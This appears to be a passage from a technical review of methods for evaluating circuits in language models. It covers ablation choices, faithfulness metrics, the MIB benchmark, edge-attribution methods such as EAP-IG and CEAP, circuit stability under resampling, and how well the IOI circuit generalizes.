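| Sports players | Heads, MLP blocks | Paths | Another prompt | Selected | Noising | Everything else |

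The last two columns together determine what a good result looks like. Noising the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and denoising the circuit should restore it. Noising everything else should leave the behaviour intact, and denoising everything else should not improve the counterfactual run.

Denoising the circuit and noising everything else are different tests, although in both cases the output should match the full model's. Denoising the circuit's heads lets the clean signal leave them through connections outside the circuit, a weakness it shares with source-level evaluation. Noising every edge outside the circuit blocks those connections.

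### Re-testing the IOI circuit

In the original test, Wang and colleagues averaged each head's activation over about seven ABC prompts per template. They kept the circuit's heads intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Miller and colleagues varied these choices and measured the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
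|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Treat all token positions alike instead of separating the specified ones | Lower |
| Use BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. The difference between resample and mean ablation was statistically significant for whole heads but not for edges.

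Ablating edges at the specified positions gave a median score well over 100%. This is the most awkward result, because this test best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described. An edge test normally leaves fewer connections clean than a test of whole heads, so some of the connections it cut were probably lowering the logit difference. The circuit can still do the task without them, but it then poorly describes how strongly GPT-2 small prefers the right name.

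The direction of this effect doesn't generalize to other circuits. In the Pythia models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, testing only the selected edges lowered the score. They measured accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, and their edges came from an automated search.

The effect of the averaging set's size is easier to explain. Averaging over a single ABC prompt is the same as resample ablation, so a small set should behave more like resample ablation, which scores lower. As the set grows, the details of individual prompts average out.

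The scores of two other circuits also depended on the test. For one of them, the docstring circuit, edge ablation gave a much better score with average activations than with activations from another prompt. Restricting this circuit to its specified token positions gave low scores, which suggests that its heads also matter at other positions.

The sports-player circuit comes from Pythia-2.8B, and the task is to name a famous athlete's sport. There are three possible sports, and the counterfactual prompt always names an athlete from a different one. Mean ablation of the whole model left its accuracy near the chance level of 33%. Resample ablation reduced it to 0%, because the replacement activations push the model towards the other athlete's sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation, but far more under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original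 study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the sport, not a complete circuit.

### Two ways to average

A circuit's percentage score also depends on which value counts as 0%. Suppose the logit difference is 3 for the full model, 1.5 for the circuit and −3 for the fully ablated model. Dividing the circuit's value by the full model's gives 50%. Subtracting the fully ablated model's value from both first gives (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 75%. The two methods agree only if the fully ablated model's logit difference is zero or the circuit's matches the full model's.

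Averaging over prompts can make a much larger difference. A researcher can divide the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average, as Wang and colleagues did, or compute a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Here is an invented case with two prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% | 0.4 |
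| B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1000% | 0.9 |

The ratio of the means is (3.6 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 0.1) = 112%, while the mean of the ratios is (90% + 1000%) / 2 = 545%. The gap on prompt B (0.9) is only about twice the gap on prompt A (0.4), but dividing by 0.1 turns it into an error of 900 percentage points, compared with 10 on prompt A.

The ratio of the means has a different weakness, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the circuit gave 3.1 on prompt A instead of 3.6, its total would equal the model's total of 4.1 and it would score 100%, even though its output would differ from the model's by 0.9 on each prompt.

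On the IOI circuit, averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores than the original method. Across individual prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts, and urge researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

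### Are the extreme scores real failures?

Wu and colleagues, in their study of variance in circuit discovery, reply that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They measure *unfaithfulness*, which is the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1:

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

Q is the change in the output metric when the input changes from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one, so Q_model is the size of the behaviour that the circuit has to reproduce.

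One explanation for the extreme scores is that a circuit built from averages fits some prompts badly. This was tested by searching for a separate circuit for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, on one subject–verb agreement template, most of these circuits had low unfaithfulness, but one still scored about 20 even though it was tailored to its prompt.

That prompt's score also varied erratically with circuit size, from 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges to around 80 for some larger circuits. A small circuit can match the model's output on one prompt by chance, then stop matching it when more edges are added. Wu and colleagues therefore also computed a pessimistic score, which is the worst score at a given size or any larger size.

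They then correlated these scores with the size of the behaviour:

- Unfaithfulness correlated *negatively* with the size of Q_model, so prompts with a small behaviour had the worst scores.
- The gap without the division, |Q_circuit − Q_model|, correlated *positively* with the size of Q_model, so the same prompts tended to have small gaps.

This pattern suggests the division produces the extreme scores. The pattern held broadly for subject–verb agreement, IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Many individual correlations were not significant, however, often because nearly all the circuits were already faithful. On the greater-than task, the gap first rose and then fell as the behaviour grew. To check the second correlation, Wu and colleagues left out the top 30% of each template's range of behaviour sizes.

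They explain that when a prompt produces only a small behaviour, importance is spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. As the behaviour grows, the importance of the top edges increases much more than that of the minor ones. A poor score on a weak prompt may therefore not be purely an artefact, because the circuit can leave out a larger share of what the model is doing, even if the missing part is small in absolute terms.

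The reply also explains only part of what Miller and colleagues found. Near-zero denominators can explain scores in the tens of thousands of percent, but they are a less obvious explanation for the wide spread of scores in the middle half of the prompts. A few such denominators would barely move a median, and they can't explain why the median changes when the researcher ablates edges instead of heads.

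Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of the means for scoring a circuit on a whole dataset. Search methods usually average each edge's importance over prompts, so this score is consistent with how the circuit was found. It also gives less weight to prompts where the model barely shows the behaviour. These are good reasons to use it as the main score, but the cancellation problem remains. Also reporting the typical gap in logits would reveal any cancellation without dividing by a small number.

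### Does the ablation define the task?

Disagreements about a trained model's circuit are hard to settle because nobody knows the correct circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. At each token, their main example, X-Proportion, outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

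The compiled model has two layers, and the program uses only the first MLP block and the second layer's attention head. An edge also runs directly from the input to that head, but the head uses it only for each token's position.

- Under *resample ablation*, the replacement comes from another input of the same length, where the third token is still third. The positions survive, the output doesn't change, and the edge doesn't belong to the circuit.
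- Under *zero ablation*, the positions disappear and the output is wrong, so the edge belongs to the circuit.

This had affected an earlier comparison of search methods. The ACDC paper tested three methods that all used or approximated resample ablation, but it treated the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit. All three methods seemed to fail. Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resample ablation, and they adapted two of the methods to score edges rather than whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, both on X-Proportion and on a second compiled model that reverses a sequence.

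Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't define an optimal circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that determines which name.

The compiled model supports the slightly narrower conclusion that the choice of ablation changes the circuit but not the mechanism. Its program is the same whichever ablation is used, and nobody disputes that the head uses position. One circuit shows which connections the program needs, and the other shows which connections carry information that differs between inputs.

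Only some of the choices in the re-test change the circuit's task. The replacement value and the counterfactual prompt do, because they determine which information the circuit receives without having to compute it. A larger averaging set only gives a better estimate of the same average, and the choice between the two ways of averaging only changes how the researcher summarises the errors.

The advice about zero ablation is also less safe outside compiled models. In X-Proportion, setting the edge to zero removes exactly the position signal. In a trained model, it can also disrupt later layers that have never received a zero, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. A component that looks necessary under zero ablation may therefore have nothing to do with whether the model outputs a name.

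### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

A score of 87% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into three strict statistical tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit. They allowed the proportion to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
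- *Independence*: after the researcher ablates the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

The tests covered two Tracr models and four circuits from trained models. The induction circuit, from a two-layer model, continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

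| Circuit | Share of prompts on which it beats the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | Identical by design | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 0.03 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 0.24 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 0.07 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 0.10 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The docstring circuit's pass is doubtful, since the paper's appendix lists it among the circuits that fail minimality.

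The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much, so failing it doesn't show that a circuit is bad. A circuit that always fell short of the model by a thousandth of a logit would fail, while one that overshot by 5 logits on half the prompts and undershot by 5 on the rest would pass.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data don't provide enough evidence against it, so a weak test is easier to pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference. The dataset for the induction circuit had only 40 sequences, so passing the independence test is weaker evidence in that circuit's favor.

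They also compared circuits with random ones, which is an easier test to pass. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four trained-model circuits did more damage than ablating an equally large random set of edges from outside it. These circuits are not arbitrary, but some are larger than necessary. The greater-than circuit could lose about half its edges and the IOI circuit about a fifth with little effect on faithfulness.

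The damage from removing a circuit also depends on what replaces its activations. On the IOI and greater-than tasks, ablating the whole model with activations from another prompt did less damage than ablating only the circuit. This is possible because replacing every activation gives the model's normal output on the other prompt, whereas replacing only some mixes activations from two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

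### A shared benchmark

If every study chooses its own test, no one can tell whether a new search method is better than an old one. MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, makes the comparison fair by fixing the counterfactuals and the output metric, which is a logit difference. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, questions about an object's colour and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Researchers submit their circuits for scoring on a private test set.

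The benchmark measures faithfulness from the fully ablated model:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Instead of testing one circuit, MIB tests a series of them, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If C_k is the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two scores are:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1

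The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is higher when circuits perform the task better. The *integrated circuit–model distance* (CMD) is lower when circuits behave more like the full model. If f were 0.5 at every size, CPR and CMD would both be 0.5. If f were 1.5 at every size, CMD would still be 0.5, but CPR would be 1.5. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that help performance, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does, including the effects of components that hurt performance.

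In the original comparison, the best all-round method was a version of edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient approximation described earlier. This version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, then reported results for eight methods from three competing teams. These are some of the scores for GPT-2 small on IOI:

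| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EAP with counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG with counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Average of four methods' scores | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| Filtering out edges with unstable effects | 0.02 | 1.89 |

Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure. A CPR of 2.43 means that f averages 2.43, so its average distance from 1 must be at least 1.43, not the 0.03 in the CMD column. Each method must therefore have produced different circuits for the two measures, presumably by favouring helpful edges for CPR and strong edges of either sign for CMD.

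MIB's ranking of methods is also weak evidence about which ablation is right. The benchmark evaluates circuits with counterfactual ablation, and the first two rows show that methods that search with the same ablation score best. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the search then resembles the test.

Later work has used both measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD for its attribution method on Llama 3.1, while *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses CPR for its main comparison with earlier methods. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that the Matryoshka circuits for IOI substantially overshoot GPT-2 small, which improves their CPR score but worsens their CMD score. Circuits from their own method, JuntaLearner, had better CMD scores.

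They also object that both measures give small circuits too little weight. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the range of k, while half the range lies between the half-size circuit and the full model. Because the calculation interpolates linearly across that last half, a method that recovered nothing until it included the whole model would get a CMD of about 0.75 instead of 1, and random circuits in GPT-2 small did score 0.75.

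Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two measures of effects that faithfulness doesn't capture. *Kill* is the damage from patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching every candidate component. *Net* subtracts the average damage to other tasks, so a circuit full of general-purpose heads scores poorly. JuntaLearner scored highest on both. Its lead on kill is less surprising because its training rewards sets of heads whose removal does the most damage.

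Kill also has a weakness, since backup components can hide the damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched heads in GPT-2 small, they measured an effect of 0.14 for the Name Movers and 0.74 for the backups. They then averaged over runs that held some later heads at their clean values, so that those heads couldn't compensate. The effect rose to 1.16 for the Name Movers and fell to 0.60 for the backups, reversing the ranking.

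A method's leaderboard ranking may not hold on other tests either. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the accuracy of equal-sized ACDC and EAP-IG circuits at continuing repeated sequences. In the four larger Pythia models, the EAP-IG circuits kept 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to be comparably faithful.

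More submissions won't show whether a high-scoring circuit is the right one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. MIB therefore includes a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, and scores each method by how well it ranks that circuit's edges above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patching every edge exactly scored only 0.28 on this model, although it had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may have lowered its score. Even when the circuit is known, someone still has to decide whether an edge that carries the same information on every prompt belongs in it, as X-Proportion showed.

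## Does the same circuit come back when the data are resampled?

A faithfulness score applies to one circuit, but different prompts might have led to another. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat a published circuit as a statistical estimate, like an average height from a survey. On this view, researchers should report how much the circuit would change if they drew a new sample of prompts.

### From scores to a circuit

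Most automated searches average each edge's scores over many prompt pairs, then keep either the edges whose average passes a cutoff or a fixed number with the largest averages, such as the top three of five. The scores vary continuously, but the search either keeps or drops each edge.

| Edge | Average in first sample | Average in second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.61 |
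| C | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The first sample gives a circuit with edges A, B and C, and the second gives one with edges A, B and D. No score differs by more than 0.02 between the samples, but the circuits share only two of the four edges found in either, so their Jaccard index is 0.5.

Larger samples rank edges more reliably. Suppose the true averages of C and D are 0.30 and 0.29, and each edge's score has a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, a sample of 100 prompts will put C and D in the wrong order about 32% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 about 7% of the time. Edge A stays in the circuit at either sample size. But GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so many will usually be nearly tied around the cutoff.

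A standard deviation of half the mean is realistic. Méloux and colleagues found about that much variation when they patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. (The paper's main text says IOI, but the figure's caption and an appendix point to greater-than.) When they estimated the same effects with a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.30, a ranking based on 1,000 prompts would still put C and D in the wrong order about 23% of the time.

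### Two fast approximations

Exact patching takes a separate run for every edge on every prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this with the gradient formula that Haklay and colleagues adapted for token positions:

score of edge u→v = (z*_u − z_u) · ∇_v M(x)

As before, this multiplies the change in the sending component's activation by the metric's gradient at the receiving component's input, computed on the clean prompt x. Scoring every edge requires only one run on each prompt and one backward pass. The approximation is first-order, so it assumes that the gradient at the clean prompt stays the same all the way to the counterfactual.

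That assumption can fail badly. Suppose the output is min(1, a), and the activation a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the slope at a = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates an effect of (0 − 3) × 0 = 0.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average the gradient over m inputs on the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings, x* and x:

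score of edge u→v = (z*_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v M(x* + (k/m)(x − x*)), with k running from 1 to m

This is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. Suppose *a* changes in proportion to the input in the example. With five steps, the number Hanna and colleagues used, EAP-IG measures the slope at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is −0.6. With many steps, the score approaches the exact value of −1.

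On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with exact patching scores, and EAP's correlation was lower on every task. But EAP-IG was better than EAP at finding exact patching's top edges only for roughly the first 50 edges. On IOI, scored by logit difference, circuits from exact patching soon exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while circuits from both approximations levelled off at about 0.6.

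After choosing edges, Hanna and colleagues prune any component left without an incoming or outgoing connection, along with its edges. Whether an edge survives can therefore depend on another edge's score. On subject–verb agreement, EAP gave too low a score to the essential edge from the input to the first MLP block, and pruning removed every edge from EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. When an edge's score is near the cutoff, a small change in that score could likewise remove a whole chain of edges.

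### Drawing the prompts again

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. Circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Shared edges if both circuits had 100 | Mean circuit error |
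|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap: redraw from the same dataset, with replacement | 0.56 | 72 | 0.44 |
| Generate a new dataset | 0.79 | 88 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.80 | 89 | 0.15 |

The third column gives the number of shared edges, s. Two circuits of 100 edges contain 200 − s distinct edges in total, so the index is J = s / (200 − s), and therefore s = 200J / (1 + J). For J = 0.56, s is 112 / 1.56, or about 72. Two random sets of 100 edges in GPT-2 small would share fewer than one on average, so the search is not selecting edges at random. But about 28 of the edges in each circuit are missing from the other, so an edge's presence in one circuit is weak support for a claim about that edge.

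It is odd that the bootstrap gives the lowest overlap, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new samples of the same size. This is probably because the prompts weren't comparable. For IOI, the study used an existing dataset from Hanna and colleagues and a generator from Wang and colleagues, presumably for the first and second rows. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error on IOI was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 on newly generated data, a gap that sampling noise is unlikely to produce. The difference between 0.56 and 0.79 may therefore be due more to the datasets than to the kind of resampling.

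GPT-2 small scored a perfect 1.00 on subject–verb agreement in the first two rows, but at the default settings its circuit for that task was a single edge. Without this case, the averages for those rows fall to 0.50 and 0.76. The paraphrase row doesn't include subject–verb agreement. On the five combinations of model and task that all three rows cover, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. Wu and colleagues, however, found much less overlap between templates.

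Circuits were less stable in the larger models. On IOI, the bootstrap index was 0.67 in GPT-2 small, 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 in its instruction-tuned version.

### Keeping the prompts and changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also held the prompts fixed and ran seven versions of the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They varied the scoring formula, the replacement value and whether to combine an edge's scores by sum or median. They compared each circuit with the median circuit for the task. The lowest index was 0.07 on IOI, 0.09 on greater-than and 0.53 on subject–verb agreement.

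The first two figures are less dramatic than they look because the circuits had only 3 to 33 edges. With an index of 0.07, circuits of nine and six edges shared one of the 14 edges found in either. With an index of 0.09, circuits of 10 and 28 edges shared three of 35. The circuits were small because the search began with 30 edges, added more only until some path joined the input to the output, and then pruned the rest.

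The IOI circuits also reproduced the model's behavior poorly. Five of the seven, including the one that scored 0.07, disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. Those five also had the same KL divergence from the model to two significant figures. The few edges they kept may have had almost no effect on the output, in which case swapping them for others would not make the circuits any worse. So although this experiment is good evidence that the settings matter, it only weakly supports the idea that the model has several ways of doing IOI.

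Larger circuits can be just as sensitive to the scoring method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits of heads and whole MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. They compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a relevance signal passed back through the layers. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a mean index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

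The circuits vary, but some edges recur often. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits from GPT-2 small while changing several settings at once, and only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and a handful in more than 80%. A list of these frequencies would be more informative than any single circuit.

### Weighting the steps properly

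EAP-IG gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, although an activation may barely move in one step and jump in the next. Wu and colleagues propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which multiplies each slope by the distance the activation moves in that step. For one number a in an edge's activation, the two scores are:

EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × (1/K) Σ M′_k

CEAP: Σ M′_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

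K is the number of steps from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one, and M′_k is the slope of the metric with respect to a at step k. The steps run in the opposite direction from those in the earlier formulas, which only flips the sign. An edge's score is the sum over all the numbers in its activation.

Wu and colleagues give an example with two activations that contribute separately to the output:

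| Step | First activation moves | Its slope | Second activation moves | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Multiplying and adding gives the true effects, 2/3 for the first activation and 1 for the second. CEAP returns exactly these. EAP-IG multiplies the first activation's total movement of 5/3 by its average slope of 2/3, which gives 1.11, and it scores the second at 3 × 1/3 = 1. It therefore ranks the weaker one higher. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, but in the same order.)

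CEAP provably ranks contributions by their exact patching effects when the output is a sum of separate branches. The residual stream is a sum, but later layers mix its contents nonlinearly, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a whole transformer. The theorem also doesn't address sampling. The argument that CEAP lowers variance is that EAP-IG's wrong weights add noise to the scores, which CEAP removes.

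Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task, handled each template separately, and compared all six pairs of the resulting circuits. They used four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. Wu and colleagues report the results as curves for each template and circuit size and don't give an average improvement. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful.

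*Beyond Patching* tries to gain stability another way. It averages gradients over five paraphrases of each prompt and uses no counterfactuals in the search. Its top ten heads for IOI in GPT-2 small all belong to the circuit found by Wang and colleagues, but the same is true of EAP-IG's top ten.

### Why two searches can disagree

Low overlap can have different causes, and a better score like CEAP's addresses only one of them.

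| Cause | What more prompts would do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation noise | Reduce it | Compare small and large samples from one template |
| Real variation between prompts | Fix the average, but not the differences behind it | Search for a circuit on each kind of prompt separately |
| Several equally good circuits | Possibly nothing | Test whether each circuit is faithful on the same prompts |

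Real differences between prompts can look like noise once effects are averaged. Suppose that half the prompts rely on edge C, with an effect of 0.6, and the other half rely equally on edge D. Both edges average 0.3 however many prompts the researcher adds, and a cutoff that admits only one of them gives a circuit that fails on half the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found signs of such variation with EAP-IG. It compared pairs of circuits for variants of the same task, and each circuit was faithful on the other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. That number should have been higher if noise had merely swapped a few edges with nearly equal scores.

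Equally good circuits can exist even for a single prompt. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines *circuit non-uniqueness* as a model having two different circuits that both stay within a set tolerance of its performance on the same task distribution. The non-uniqueness is *strong* if the circuits also share few edges. With unlimited data, a fixed search procedure would return the same circuit every time even if others were equally good, so high overlap under resampling can't rule out an alternative. Méloux and colleagues find what may be a sign of alternatives in GPT-2 small, where the Jaccard indices cluster around several values instead of one.

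Hanna and colleagues accept that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but expect a circuit that is also complete to be relatively unique. For example, a circuit that includes only one of an OR gate's two inputs can be faithful, but a complete circuit must include both.

### Is 0.8 the right bar?

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report the mean Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error under bootstrap resampling, and tentatively suggest an index of 0.8 as the minimum for a stable circuit. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task reaches 0.8 under the bootstrap, and its circuit has a single edge. With newly generated data, four of the eight reach it.

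The threshold is harder for small circuits to meet. Two ten-edge circuits that share nine edges have an index of 9/11, or 0.82, and pass, but two eight-edge circuits that share seven have an index of 7/9, or 0.78, and fail. A circuit that contained every edge in the model would always score 1. The index also counts all edges equally, so losing the edge from the input to the first MLP block lowers the index no more than losing a trivial one.

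Passing doesn't show that a circuit is good, either. On new data for subject–verb agreement, the circuits in Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.80 but disagreed with the model on 77% of prompts. A circuit can also be stable because it consists of components that the model uses across many tasks. Li and Subramani built a circuit for each prompt, then built a task circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit was also in the task circuit, but ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. Circuits built from individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but their median overlap with the task circuit was only 3.9%.

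An index well below 0.8 is a good reason not to interpret individual edges. Readers can conclude little from a higher index unless they also know the circuit's size and error, the number of prompts and the resampling method. Publishing how often each edge appeared would be more useful than setting a threshold, because a circuit that falls below the threshold may still contain edges that appear in nearly every resample.

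## Does a circuit found on one kind of prompt work on others?

Resampling repeats the search for a circuit on new prompts. A different test keeps a finished circuit fixed and changes only the prompts. The faithfulness score can then change because of either the circuit or the full model. Suppose that on the original prompts the logit difference is 3.5 for the model and 3.1 for the circuit. Here are three invented results on new prompts:

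| Full model | Circuit | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.4 | The circuit fails: it lacks something the model uses on these prompts |
| 3.5 | 3.1 | The circuit works, though possibly for a different reason |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | The model's behaviour has changed and the circuit's hasn't |

A researcher has to examine the components of the circuit in the second row to find out whether it works for the same reason as before. Real cases can also combine these outcomes, as IOI does.

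### Repeating the indirect object

According to the published account of IOI, GPT-2 small discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which this rule should fail. *DoubleIO* inserts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so both names occur twice and the rule leaves no name to output. *TripleIO* also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times and a model that suppressed the most frequent name would answer "John". The correct answer to both prompts is still "Mary".

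They ran the full model and the original 26-head circuit on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model does worse on the new prompts, but its logit difference of 2.12 still gives "Mary" 89% of the two names' combined probability. The circuit hardly changes, even though the rule it supposedly implements no longer gives an answer.

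Nainani and colleagues attribute the circuit's success to the test rather than to the model. Because the original prompts had only one repeated name, the test keeps the Duplicate Token heads' activations only at the second "John" and replaces them with averages elsewhere. On a DoubleIO prompt, this removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated but keeps the one for "John", so the S-Inhibition heads suppress only the wrong name. They call this *S2 Hacking*, after the second mention of the subject.

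The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention. Two other S-Inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to answer correctly.

Nainani and colleagues then restored the paths from the second "Mary" to the Duplicate Token heads and the Previous Token heads. This added 10 edges to the circuit's 110 and lowered its DoubleIO logit difference to 1.62. Faithfulness improved only slightly, because the circuit's logit difference went from 0.60 above the model's to 0.50 below it. On TripleIO, where they added 20 edges, the gap shrank from 1.95 to 0.25. They also repeated the path patching search on the new prompts and found the same heads as before.

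So the list of heads was right, but the account of what they do was incomplete. "Discard any name that occurs twice" describes their combined effect when only one name repeats. When both names repeat, the same heads carry two competing signals, and something else must determine which one prevails. Nainani and colleagues suggest Previous Token head 2.2, which attends much more to whichever name comes first. Both the model and the expanded circuit do better when "Mary" comes first. This evidence is mostly from attention patterns, so head 2.2 is only a candidate.

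### Searching for the worst prompts

A circuit can also fail on prompts from its original task. The re-test of IOI had already found that scores varied widely across individual prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. For each task, it paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 counterfactual prompts and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's for all one million pairs.

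In the first experiment, any clean prompt could be paired with any counterfactual. In the second, pairs were matched as in the original datasets, so an IOI prompt and its counterfactual had the same place and object.

| Circuit | Any pair: mean | Any pair: worst | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
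| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

They defend the free pairing by arguing that nothing in the published explanation of IOI depends on the place or the object. That is reasonable, but free pairing tests a stronger claim than the original study did, and matching alone cuts the IOI mean by almost nine-tenths. The matched results are the fairer test of the original circuit, but even in those results the worst IOI pair is 15 times as bad as the average one.

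With free pairing, the circuit's top answer was "them" on eight of the ten worst IOI pairs. In the counterfactuals, a third person gives something after two others have been named, so "them" would be a natural continuation. The circuit was probably completing the counterfactual prompt instead of the original.

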